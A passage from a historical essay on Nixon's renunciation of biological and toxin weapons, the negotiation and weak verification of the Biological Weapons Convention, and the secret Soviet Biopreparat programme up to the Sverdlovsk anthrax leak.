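| Give up all toxin weapons | Elliot Richardson, under secretary of state; Gerard Smith, head of the arms control agency; Shakespeare |

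Kissinger told Nixon in the covering memorandum that toxins do not cause contagious disease and "are therefore non-epidemic". He was not convinced that they would be militarily useful, but he did not want to give up a possible weapon before researchers knew what it could do. He worried more that if the United States renounced one weapon made by chemical means, people would ask why it should not renounce them all.

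Nixon rejected this advice and gave up all toxin weapons. Someone wrote "Option III" above his initials on the memorandum. Tucker and Mahan attribute the words to Nixon, but the State Department's editors describe the handwriting as unknown in a note that Mauroni reprints. The White House announced the decision on 14 February, and six days later Kissinger ordered the military to confine its toxin work to defensive research.

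Meselson believes that a single page he wrote changed Nixon's mind. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled that Nixon made the decision in Florida, and that Kissinger spent part of the evening telephoning to find a copy of Meselson's paper on toxins. The paper included a section on the president's authority and credibility, built around a Washington Post editorial writer's question about how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Kissinger later told Meselson that this section was the only part of the paper that had mattered to the president.

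This is a second-hand memory from more than fifty years earlier. The remark also cannot be quite right as he quotes it, because Nixon had not renounced nerve gas. But the story fits the January minutes, in which several officials said that keeping toxins would make the November announcement look insincere. Nixon also had little to lose, since the existing stocks had hardly any military value.

### Five explanations

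Historians and participants have offered at least five reasons for Nixon's decision. Most of them combine several.

Tucker and Mahan, like most writers on the subject, emphasize that biological weapons had little military utility compared with nuclear ones. Mauroni calls this explanation popular but insufficient. He asks whether the president would automatically escalate to nuclear weapons if an enemy used germs against American troops. Wheeler had raised the same danger. This is a good objection to relying on nuclear threats, but a biological response would still be slow.

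Kissinger told Nixon that some of his advisers also considered chemical weapons unnecessary because the country had tactical nuclear weapons. So the nuclear arsenal cannot by itself explain why Nixon kept chemical weapons and gave up biological ones. Differences between the two mattered more. Chemical weapons acted quickly enough to be used in retaliation, the NATO allies wanted that capability, and American intelligence had information about Soviet and Warsaw Pact exercises with chemical weapons but none about exercises with biological weapons.

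Nixon publicly justified the decision by citing the danger of uncontrolled effects. Jonathan Tucker rejected this explanation in *Biological warfare*, his 2000 review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the American programme. He called the stated reasons "demonstrably false", because field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably and those in the arsenal were not contagious. He was right about contagion but overconfident about predictability, since the trials left the effects on people uncertain. Even if the stated reasons were mistaken, officials could have believed them and acted on them.

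Another explanation is that Nixon wanted to keep other countries from acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb". Meselson made this case for years. In the interview, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick in 1963, where a colonel told him that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States, which could afford the most expensive weapons, had good reason to keep cheap ones from spreading.

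Other writers emphasise public relations. Robert McElroy, in *Morality and American Foreign Policy* (1992), stresses that the public found biological weapons morally repugnant. James Revill, in a 2018 work on the history of the BWC, points to international arms control and suggests that Nixon may have wanted to draw attention away from Vietnam, where American use of tear gas and herbicides was attracting criticism. Tucker made a similar suggestion in his review, and added that giving up biological weapons allowed Nixon to keep the option of modernising the chemical arsenal. He wrote this before the State Department published the minutes of the November meeting, where Laird's remarks strongly support his point about chemical weapons. The evidence on Vietnam is less direct. Laird and others defended tear gas at the meeting, but nobody proposed using the biological decision to protect it.

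Finally, biological weapons had few defenders in the government. David Goldman's *The Generals and the Germs* (2009) examines how Army leaders responded to the review. According to the minutes, the military offered little resistance at the end. Wheeler told the council that no other country in the "free world" had a biological weapons programme, so there were no allies to object either.

Nixon's decisions on four kinds of weapon provide a rough test of these explanations.

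| Weapon | Could the harm spread? | Usefulness, as officials saw it | Public revulsion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal germs | Over a wide area; the stocked agents were rarely contagious | Little, beside nuclear weapons | Strong | Renounced, November 1969 |
| Incapacitating germs | Over a wide area; some could persist in animals | Some if used first, little in reply | Probably strong, as few people distinguished them from lethal germs | Renounced, November 1969 |
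| Toxins | With the wind, but not by contagion | Small at present, unknown in future | Strong, by association with germs | Renounced, February 1970 |
| Lethal chemical weapons | With the wind, but not by contagion | Needed to deter and answer chemical attack | Strong, after the sheep and Okinawa | Kept for retaliation |

Neither contagion nor revulsion explains these outcomes. Nixon renounced toxins after Kissinger had told him that they could not cause epidemics, and he kept chemical weapons, which had caused most of the scandals. He also kept tear gas and herbicides, which the military was using in Vietnam and which had drawn much of the criticism.

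Usefulness explains the decision better. Nixon kept the weapons that the armed forces were using or expected to need for retaliation, and gave up those that would have been useful mainly if used first. The most informative case is incapacitating germs, which were the country's only effective incapacitating weapons. The Joint Chiefs could describe specific operations for them, so they were more plausibly useful than lethal germs. But those operations all involved using the weapons first, which most of Nixon's advisers thought would be too politically damaging.

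The decision on toxins fits this explanation less well. Kissinger and DuBridge wanted to keep open the possibility of a future toxin weapon, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep every option, but Nixon refused. Although toxins' low utility made refusing easy, he seems to have gone further than Kissinger advised because he wanted to protect the credibility of his November announcement. Public relations probably decided the toxin question. In November, it had helped to decide how Nixon presented a choice his advisers already favoured.

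The comparison cannot show whether Nixon gave up biological weapons because they had little military use or because few people defended them, since generals tend to fight for the weapons they find useful. It also provides little evidence on whether he wanted to discourage cheap weapons, the "poor man's atomic bomb". That would explain why he gave up germs and toxins, but Mauroni notes that people have used the same nickname for chemical weapons, which Nixon kept.

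Officials had doubted the value of biological weapons for years without closing the programme. In 1969 the scandals, pressure from Congress and Laird's request forced Nixon to decide, and he found that hardly anyone would defend the weapons. There was also some urgency at the United Nations, where the American ambassador, Charles Yost, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy remained unsettled. But Yost mainly wanted the Geneva Protocol ratified, and the United States could have ratified it without giving up its stocks.

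### The message to other countries

Tucker made a more serious charge in his review. He argued that Nixon renounced biological weapons to tell other countries that the weapons had little military utility and were not worth the effort. Tucker considered this message misleading because the secret trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a massive scale.

Some evidence suggests that officials considered the effect on other countries. At the October meeting, everyone agreed that a state could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones. In the toxin review, Richardson and Smith warned that American interest in toxins might encourage interest elsewhere. Kissinger also had Meselson's papers. But he did not list discouraging other countries among the arguments in his options paper of 17 November, and the minutes of the next day's meeting do not mention it. The records show that the argument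 was circulating among officials, but they contain no plan to deceive anyone.

Whether the message was misleading depends on who received it. Biological weapons added little to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads, and American officials could say so honestly. A poor country without nuclear weapons might gain much more from them, which is why Meselson wanted to discourage such countries. Their governments would be misled only if they assumed that the American judgement also applied to them.

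A foreign general could easily conclude from Nixon's warning that biological weapons were powerful, and Nixon did not say they were useless. If he wanted to persuade other governments that the weapons were not worth having, he chose his words badly, and his most persuasive evidence was that the United States was giving up its own.

Regis called the renunciation "one of the grandest failures in recent political history", because the Soviet Union and others continued their programmes. Tucker thought this much too harsh. He believed that many more states would probably have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept them, and he attributed their restraint to the legitimacy the weapons lost when the United States gave them up. That loss of legitimacy would deter even a government that knew how destructive the weapons were.

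### Uncontrollability as a reason and as a justification

Doubts about whether biological weapons could be controlled contributed to the decision, mostly by lowering officials' estimate of their usefulness. Without those doubts, Nixon would probably have made the same choice, because the delay in retaliating, the nuclear arsenal and Laird's concern for chemical weapons would all have remained. If the military had thought germ weapons essential, fear of their effects might well not have been enough to make him give them up, since the United States kept nuclear weapons, whose fallout can also drift across borders.

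Nixon may have feared global epidemics more than his advisers did. Meselson recalled giving Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's 1969 novel about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger passed it to the president and later said it had made a big impression on Nixon. If so, it could help explain why Nixon spoke of global epidemics when the staff papers were much more cautious. The only evidence is Meselson's memory of what Kissinger told him, and no one at the November meeting seems to have mentioned the book.

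Uncontrollability was much more important as a public justification. Nixon could hardly announce that he was giving up biological weapons partly to protect nerve gas. He could have said that nuclear weapons made them redundant, but that would have sounded odd in a statement he presented as an initiative toward peace. The danger of uncontrollable disease was a reason the public could accept, and it helped separate the biological and chemical programmes, as Laird wanted. In the written statement, Nixon mentioned uncontrollable consequences when discussing biological weapons but not when discussing the chemical weapons he was keeping.

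Taken literally, Nixon's public justification for renouncing biological weapons gave him no reason to renounce toxins. But he had condemned germ warfare so strongly that his advisers doubted whether he could keep anything the public associated with it. The justification had played only a modest part in the November decision, but by February it had made toxins harder for him to keep.

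## How did the decision lead to a treaty without inspections?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections because the Soviet Union would not accept them and the United States had little reason to insist on them after giving up its own germ weapons. American officials knew in 1969 that they could not detect violations without inspectors. They accepted the treaty anyway, partly because they doubted the weapons were worth much.

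### From two drafts to one

Britain had opened the negotiation four months before Nixon's announcement. On 10 July 1969 it submitted a draft treaty covering only biological weapons to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which soon grew to 26 members and became the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, the draft would have banned producing, possessing and using these weapons in any circumstances, as well as research aimed at making agents for hostile purposes. American diplomats were still waiting for the NSSM 59 review, so they commented on the draft without committing themselves. Britain submitted a revised version on 26 August.

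Many delegations disliked the idea of dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. On 19 September Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, announced at the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union and its allies were proposing a single treaty against chemical and biological weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the Soviet representative argued that the Geneva Protocol and the General Assembly had always treated the two together, and warned that a ban on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. Moscow and most members of the Geneva committee wanted every state to join the Geneva Protocol first, which was awkward for Washington because the United States and Japan were the only major states outside it.

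A joint ban would have required the United States to give up the nerve gas that Laird and the Joint Chiefs most wanted to keep. American diplomats replied that armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars, and that many states held them as a deterrent and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. They argued that biological weapons presented "less intractable problems", so a ban on them should not have to wait for one on chemical weapons.

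After November 1969 the United States could argue for the British approach with more authority, because it had already done what the treaty would require. Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. But the talks made no progress in 1970. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies presented a new draft limited to biological weapons and toxins.

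Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that Moscow had abandoned a "long standing position with propaganda appeal" for serious negotiation. Kissinger briefed the president on the change that spring in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, noting that the Soviet draft contained most of the important concepts in the British one. Washington agreed to work from the Soviet text but planned to reject several clauses that implied that the Geneva Protocol already prohibited tear gas and herbicides in war.

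The American and Soviet representatives, who jointly chaired the Geneva conference, submitted identical texts of the treaty on 5 August 1971. The General Assembly commended the treaty on 16 December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because its representative thought the international controls inadequate. China took no part in the negotiations, and in 1972 its representative called the treaty a "sham" and criticised it for leaving out chemical weapons.

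| | British draft, July 1969 | Soviet draft, September 1969 | Treaty, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Biological | Chemical and biological | Biological and toxin |
| Main bans | Hostile research, production, possession, use | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition | Development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention, transfer |
| Checks on compliance | Complaints, then investigation under the UN | Each state polices itself | Complaints to the Security Council |

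### Why nobody insisted on inspectors

Soviet negotiators had long rejected on-site inspection as a cover for espionage. The British draft did not provide for it either, so the Americans would have had to demand it as a new condition, against Soviet opposition and without much support.

When the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group set out the arguments against supporting the British draft for the National Security Council, it wrote that the draft gave no assurance of compliance, because it had no on-site verification and "violations could not be detected by unilateral means alone". Unilateral means are the methods a state can use from outside, with satellites, intercepted messages and spies. They worked fairly well for nuclear missiles, and the first Soviet-American agreement to limit those, signed in May 1972, relied on satellites instead of inspectors. But satellites can show how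 many missile silos a country has far more easily than they can show what a laboratory is growing. The group also worried that a government that had accepted one unverifiable treaty would find it harder to refuse the next.

But the group also listed a strong argument for a treaty. If the United States was going to limit itself to research anyway, a treaty would leave it no less secure. If the Soviet Union meant to build biological weapons whatever it signed, the United States would face those weapons, and have none of its own, with or without the treaty. If some other government was undecided, the treaty might discourage it from building them. So once Nixon had renounced the weapons, signing seemed to carry little risk and might do some good.

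This argument is sound if a treaty would not change how carefully the United States watched or prepared. But a government that trusts an empty promise may spend less on intelligence and vaccines than it would without one. The group did not list this among its objections, though it did call for better intelligence on other countries' programmes and more emphasis on defence.

By 1971 officials had stopped treating the lack of inspections as a serious objection. Kissinger told Nixon that inspections could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". Since the weapons also had "questionable utility", all the agencies considered a complaint procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate". Even the Joint Chiefs, who had wanted to keep the weapons, helped write the negotiating instructions.

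The word "hence" was unjustified, because the lack of a better procedure does not make a procedure adequate. The agencies could tolerate this one because they judged biological weapons to be of doubtful use to a nuclear power. If Soviet planners thought the weapons more useful than American officials did, the lack of inspections would be much more dangerous.

The American position on chemical weapons suggests that the country's earlier renunciation of biological weapons helped lead it to accept a biological weapons treaty without inspections. Chemical factories, like biological ones, are hard to check from outside, yet American diplomats said that states would want reliable assurance before giving up chemical weapons. The United States still had chemical weapons to lose, but it had already renounced biological weapons, so any agreement that bound other countries looked like a gain. Kissinger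 told Nixon that it was in the American interest to hold others to a policy the country had already adopted.

Nixon gave up a bargaining chip, but a weak one. In its discussion of chemical weapons, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had warned that eliminating them unilaterally would remove "a major bargaining lever" for sound arms control. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons, but the United States had few of them ready for use, and it is hard to believe that Moscow would have opened its laboratories to foreigners in return for them.

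Even inside a facility, inspectors would also have struggled to tell permitted work from prohibited work. The British told their NATO allies in July 1969 that parties could still produce biological agents for purposes such as vaccines, and their draft did not try to fix how much production or testing a defensive programme could justify. In *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), a booklet for the public, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that disease research for peaceful and for military purposes was "virtually indistinguishable", which made it extremely difficult to identify violations.

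Offensive and defensive work are harder to tell apart in a laboratory than in a factory. The plant at Pine Bluff filled munitions, which no vaccine maker needs to do. Inspectors with the right to visit suspect sites at short notice would have had a fair chance of noticing such work, or would at least have forced a government to go to some trouble to hide it. The similarity between offensive and defensive research was therefore a good reason not to expect proof from inspections, but a weaker reason to have no inspections at all.

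### What the articles require

In Article I each party promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes, which include protection and the prevention of disease. A second clause bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Because the first clause depends on purpose, the same anthrax culture may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory. This wording has let the treaty cover organisms and techniques nobody had thought of in 1972, but it also means that a government accused of a violation can nearly always offer an innocent explanation.

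The article covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". If Nixon had taken Kissinger's advice to keep the option of synthetic toxins, the United States would have had to give up that option two years later or oppose the clause.

Article II gave parties nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. They did not have to declare what they held or show anyone that they had destroyed it. Article III prohibits giving the weapons to others or helping them make any. Article IV requires each state to take the measures needed to prevent the banned activities on its own territory. The United States did not pass a law with criminal penalties until 1989, according to Jonathan Tucker's 2002 article "Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention" in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

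The treaty's articles omit two prohibitions that were in the British draft, on research and on use. The treaty does not mention research, which left room for the defensive work that Nixon had kept, including Kissinger's secret allowance for studying "offensive aspects" of the agents. The Americans decided not to insist on a ban on use, because a state without biological weapons cannot use them, and settled for a statement of intent in the preamble. The Geneva Protocol continued to cover use in war.

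The Soviet Union and the non-aligned countries obtained a promise in Article IX to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Any party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Americans had planned to propose a withdrawal clause, among other additions.

### How a complaint reaches the Security Council

If Britain had suspected in 1976 that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons, it could have asked Moscow to consult under Article V. Moscow would have had to cooperate in solving the problem, but the article sets no deadline and gives no one the right to visit any site. Britain's next step would have been a complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI, with "all possible evidence" that it was true. That evidence would have been hard to get, since most of it would have been inside Soviet buildings that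 no foreigner could enter.

The Council would then decide whether to investigate. Any of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto an investigation. Parties must cooperate with an investigation the Council has started, so by vetoing one, the Soviet Union would also have avoided any duty to let investigators in. In 1976 France and China had not joined the treaty, but either could still have blocked an inquiry into another country's breach of it.

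A veto could also leave other parties with no duty under the treaty to help the victim of an attack. Article VII requires them to help a state that asks for assistance only if the Council decides that a violation has put that state in danger.

Tucker called the complaint procedure a "political nonstarter" in 2002. In 2022 Russia used it to ask the Security Council to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Western governments considered the accusation baseless, and their votes do not show that they had anything to hide. But any one of the three could have vetoed the investigation even if every other member had supported it.

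The one way around the veto lies outside the treaty. Since 1987 the UN General Assembly has authorized the secretary-general to investigate credible reports that someone has used chemical or biological weapons. Tucker points out two weaknesses. The authority covers only use, so it does not help against a state that is quietly building a stockpile. A state can also refuse to let the investigators in, as the governments of Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan did when the UN looked into allegations of chemical and toxin warfare in the early 1980s. Those inquiries were inconclusive.

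### Signature and a long wait

The Soviet government wanted the signing to be a high-profile event. The U.S. Department of State's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* shows the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, pressing Kissinger to say whether Nixon would attend. Kissinger answered that he had strongly recommended it. They were discussing dates in late March, but governments signed the treaty in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972.

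Nixon and Kissinger talked about the ceremony in the Oval Office that day. The archivists' log of the tape, in the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13* (1972), lists topics but not the words spoken, so it is not enough to establish what Nixon privately thought of the treaty. The two men discussed press coverage of Nixon's remarks, the duty of great powers not to encourage the use of force, the coming summit in Moscow and the ongoing North Vietnamese offensive. The log has no entry about inspections or Soviet compliance. Judging by these topics, Nixon seems to have seen the ceremony largely as a chance to address Moscow about Vietnam.

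In August Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate and praised it as the first since the Second World War to bring about the "actual elimination of an entire class of weapons". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee put it aside because senators first wanted to settle whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. That dispute held up the treaty for more than two years. It delayed the treaty for every other country as well, because the treaty could not enter into force until 22 governments had ratified it, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

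President Gerald Ford's administration revived both agreements in late 1974. The Senate approved them unanimously on 16 December, Ford signed the ratifications on 22 January 1975, and the treaty entered into force on 26 March. The treaty set a deadline of 26 December for destroying stocks. In January 1976 the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to Ford that they had met it, according to the U.S. Department of State.

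In the certificates, the agencies vouched for themselves. Only months earlier, a Senate committee had found poisons that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept in defiance of Nixon's order. Senators could demand documents and testimony from an American agency, but under the treaty nobody had comparable powers over a foreign government.

### The attempt to add inspections

Members tried to make up for the missing inspections with voluntary reports. At review conferences in 1986 and 1991 they agreed to exchange information about vaccine plants, defensive programmes, past weapons work and unusual outbreaks of disease. But according to Tucker, only 70 of the 139 members sent in any declaration between 1987 and 1995, and only 11 took part every year.

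A panel of government experts then studied whether verification was technically possible. In 1993 it concluded that declarations combined with on-site inspections could increase confidence in the treaty and deter violations. This was a more modest aim than effective inspections, which Kissinger had considered and rejected in 1971.

Members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1997, and in April 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text. Each state would have had to declare the biodefence and biotechnology sites that it could most easily turn to weapons work. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these sites to check that the declarations were accurate. A state that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation at short notice, even of an undeclared site.

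Most delegations were ready to negotiate on this basis, but President George W. Bush's new administration found 37 serious problems with the text. American officials said it would fail to catch violators, create a false sense of security and burden drug and biotechnology companies. They also said it might expose secrets about American defences against germ weapons. Democracy Now! reported in *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping* that the companies feared for their trade secrets. The Pentagon wanted limits on inspections of its biodefence sites. On 25 July 2001 the United States withdrew from the talks. The other countries considered continuing without it but quickly decided not to.

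The American objections that the protocol was too weak and too intrusive could both be true. Random visits would have fallen mostly on honest companies at declared sites, while a government with a secret weapons program would have put it elsewhere. The short-notice investigations were meant to deal with that problem, and the American objections are weakest against this part of the text. Other delegations thought the protocol was flawed but struck a reasonable balance between confidence and secrecy. They had a point, because the alternative was to continue without inspections.

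The anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people in the United States, did not change the administration's mind. At a review conference that November, John Bolton, who led the American delegation, accused six states of pursuing biological weapons, four of them members of the treaty, and declared the protocol "dead". He instead offered nine voluntary measures, such as national laws against possessing the weapons and tighter control of dangerous germs. The United States was thus rejecting the only plan under discussion for inspecting the states it accused. On the last day it demanded an end to the negotiating group's mandate, and Tóth suspended the conference for a year to prevent it from failing completely. Tucker thought the voluntary measures were useful against terrorists but inadequate against governments.

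### Verification since 2022

The treaty had 144 members in 2002 and has nearly 190 today, but it still has no inspectorate. In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its subjects, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a review of a century of treaties on these weapons, found that no biological weapons treaty yet required mandatory verification and that compliance still rested largely on "multilateral trust".

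In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, using an AI system to verify compliance. This was a striking change, because the United States had ended the last serious negotiation on verification. Three months later the effort was still only a plan. In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, James Giordano (2025) of the National Defense University in Washington called the intention promising but warned that the algorithms used to look for violations could also help someone conceal them. He noted that the treaty still had no standing verification regime.

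AI might well improve on the "unilateral means" of 1969. Without anyone's permission, an AI system could compare scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images to identify a laboratory that deserved a closer look. It would be much less useful for judging what people inside the laboratory intended, unless treaty members also agreed to supply records or admit visitors. Any suspicion it raised would also have to go through the usual complaint procedure, and a permanent member of the Security Council could veto the investigation.

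Giordano doubts that anyone can fully verify research with both peaceful and military uses. He proposes stronger reporting, voluntary visits by experts from other countries and a permanent technical body to assess disputed laboratories. He would also add an annex to the treaty for members to update regularly as biotechnology changes. Voluntary visits would be easier to negotiate than the inspections in Tóth's text, but a government with a secret weapons programme could decline them.

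## What did the Soviet Union build in secret?

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for more than forty years when it signed the treaty in April 1972, and its leaders had recently approved a much larger programme. They put much of it into a new organisation, Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. The armed forces kept their own institutes, and in 1979 anthrax spores escaped from one of them in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

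Most public knowledge of the programme comes from scientists who worked for Biopreparat. The arms control scholars Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed many of them for a long history published in 2012. Leitenberg (2014) later wrote a shorter account, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, for Congress, and Zilinskas (2016) wrote another, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, for the National Defense University. The programme's records from the years when Soviet leaders made the main decisions are still secret. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its choices, though military colleagues told them some of it informally. Claims about the military's stocks and war plans therefore deserve more doubt than claims about Biopreparat's laboratories.

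### The programme before 1972

Soviet work on disease as a weapon followed years of epidemics. One Soviet epidemiologist estimated that 20 to 30 million people caught typhus between 1918 and 1922 and that about a tenth of them died. In 1925 the Red Army set up a chemical warfare agency, whose director, Yakov Fishman, opened a small biological laboratory in Moscow. Fishman reported in 1928 that biological warfare was feasible, and the military leadership secretly ordered work on both attack and defence. The Soviet Union ratified the Geneva Protocol the same year. The protocol did not forbid making biological weapons, and according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, Moscow understood it as a promise not to use them first.

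In the early 1930s the secret police ran a second laboratory in a former monastery at Suzdal, where the scientists slept in the monks' cells and needed permission to leave the grounds. The two lines of work soon merged into one army institute near Moscow. In 1937 its deputy director, Abram Berlin, caught plague during a vaccine experiment and travelled to Moscow before he had any symptoms. He infected two other people, and all three died. The city's health authorities contained the outbreak. The Kremlin had seen that the work could endanger Moscow, and it moved the institute to an island in a lake some 350 kilometres away.

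The programme combined offensive and defensive research, often in the same buildings, so a visitor to such an institute would have found real vaccine research there. Army scientists developed an anthrax vaccine for livestock as part of the defensive work. After farmers began using it widely, yearly deaths of domestic animals from anthrax fell from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960.

After the Second World War the Soviet government learned a good deal from captured members of Unit 731, the Japanese biological warfare unit in Manchuria. The Ministry of Defence added two institutes to its main one at Kirov. One, near Zagorsk outside Moscow, studied viruses. The other, at Sverdlovsk in the Urals, produced agents for weapons. Crews tested the weapons in the open air on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea.

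Zilinskas lists nine agents that the programme had turned into weapons by the early 1970s. The Americans had also developed most of them, but not smallpox or plague. Because both can pass from person to person, Nixon's warning about global epidemics fit the Soviet arsenal much better than the American one.

During a test, the wind carried smallpox virus from the island to a research ship, where it infected a scientist who took the disease home to the port of Aralsk. Zilinskas dates the accident to 1972 and counts 11 further cases, five of them fatal. According to a Soviet medical report that reached Western researchers in 2002, the outbreak happened in 1971, with ten cases and three deaths.

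By then the programme had lost momentum. Igor Domaradskij, who later worked for Biopreparat, recalled that the military command had considered closing it because it produced so little. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and had kept genetics out of teaching and research until 1964. In the late 1960s, Soviet generals had doubts about biological weapons similar to those American officials expressed in the NSSM 59 review.

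### Biopreparat and its cover

According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the programme's expansion under Leonid Brezhnev at the end of 1971. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. By either account, Soviet leaders had decided to expand the programme before their diplomats signed the treaty.

According to Zilinskas, the government issued two edicts. The first, a top-secret edict from 1971, gave high priority to military uses of modern biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The second, from 1974, promoted the same science for medicine, farming and industry. The civilian plan was genuine, since the country was well behind the West in biology, and it gave the new institutes a legitimate purpose. The Federation of American Scientists web page *Biopreparat* dates the organisation to 1973, but the agency for the microbiological industry,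 to which Biopreparat nominally belonged, issued the founding order in April 1974. That year, Biopreparat took in most of the key staff of a Defence Ministry bureau that had designed factories for both civilian and military use, so the civilian organisation had military people in it from the start.

General Yefim Smirnov, a former minister of health, was in charge of the programme. He had run the General Staff's biological warfare directorate since the 1950s, and when the General Staff replaced it with the new 15th Directorate, he ran that too, until he retired in 1985. Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare". Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo on science, had helped win political support for the expansion. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production, later became important in keeping the programme going.

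Four organisations divided the work. The Ministry of Defence directed the programme and ran its own institutes and the island test site. Biopreparat did much of the research and development on weapons against people, under the code name Ferment. The Ministry of Agriculture had its own facilities for Ekology, a parallel effort on weapons against animals and crops. The Ministry of Health also contributed institutes.

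The Soviet authorities created a special clearance for the programme, stricter than the one for nuclear weapons, and in the first years very few people even on the General Staff held it. Biopreparat's civilian work helped hide the programme from outsiders. According to the Federation of American Scientists, about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures or antidotes, so a foreign scientist could correspond with the organisation for years and hear only about medicine.

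At least seven or eight of the programme's factories were kept ready for wartime production. Leitenberg writes that if the leadership expected a major war with the United States, these plants could have begun producing agents within a year, eventually thousands of tons. Nixon had given up the same kind of readiness, on a far smaller scale, at Pine Bluff. Keeping plants on standby also made the programme easier to hide, because a standby plant need not contain anything illegal. The treaty bans agents according to their purpose, and a satellite photograph of such a plant would have shown a pharmaceutical works.

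### How large was it?

Chas (2022), relying on the 2012 history, calls the Soviet programme the longest of the twentieth century and "the largest such program by many times". It ran from 1928 until at least 1992, while the American programme lasted 27 years and the Japanese one 13.

The exact number of facilities is uncertain. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across all four organisations, plus the test site. The Federation of American Scientists attributes about forty to Biopreparat alone, including a dozen major complexes. Taken together, these counts would leave few facilities for the three ministries, so Leitenberg and the Federation probably define "facility" differently.

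The best-known estimate of Biopreparat's staff comes from Ken Alibek (born Kanatjan Alibekov), a military doctor who became its first deputy director. His 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, put the workforce at more than 30,000. If about half of them worked on cures and antidotes, some 15,000 people, including support staff, would have worked on weapons. Leitenberg's 2014 account gives no headcount.

Alibek disagrees most clearly with Leitenberg and Zilinskas about how far the weapons could reach. Alibek said the Soviet military had prepared biological warheads for intercontinental missiles aimed at American cities. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no evidence of such warheads. The only delivery systems they could confirm were small air-dropped bombs and spray equipment for medium bombers, neither of which could have reached the United States apart from Alaska. They considered China and NATO forces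 in Europe the likely targets.

Alibek held a high post and may have known things that no document confirms. But Biopreparat did not command missiles, so he was probably relying on what military colleagues told him. Leitenberg's conclusion is safer, though it rests on missing evidence, and the military has kept its files closed.

The genetic engineering that had justified the expansion was also slow to reach the arsenal. By 1990, nearly two decades into the expansion, the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents together with the means of delivering them, but its stocks still consisted of older strains without genetic modification.

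### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, lies 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow and had 1.2 million inhabitants in 1979. The leak came from a microbiology institute in a military enclosure called Compound 19. The institute belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not Biopreparat. Zilinskas describes its main task as producing pathogens in bulk for weapons, while officers there later said they had been improving a vaccine in 1979.

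News of an epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980. Later that year Soviet journals reported that anthrax had broken out among livestock south of the city and that people had eaten the meat. American agencies blamed the military institute. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States to defend the official account. Matthew Meselson, who had argued against biological weapons during Nixon's review, had been asking Moscow to let independent scientists investigate. He and several colleagues found the physicians' account plausible but wanted more evidence.

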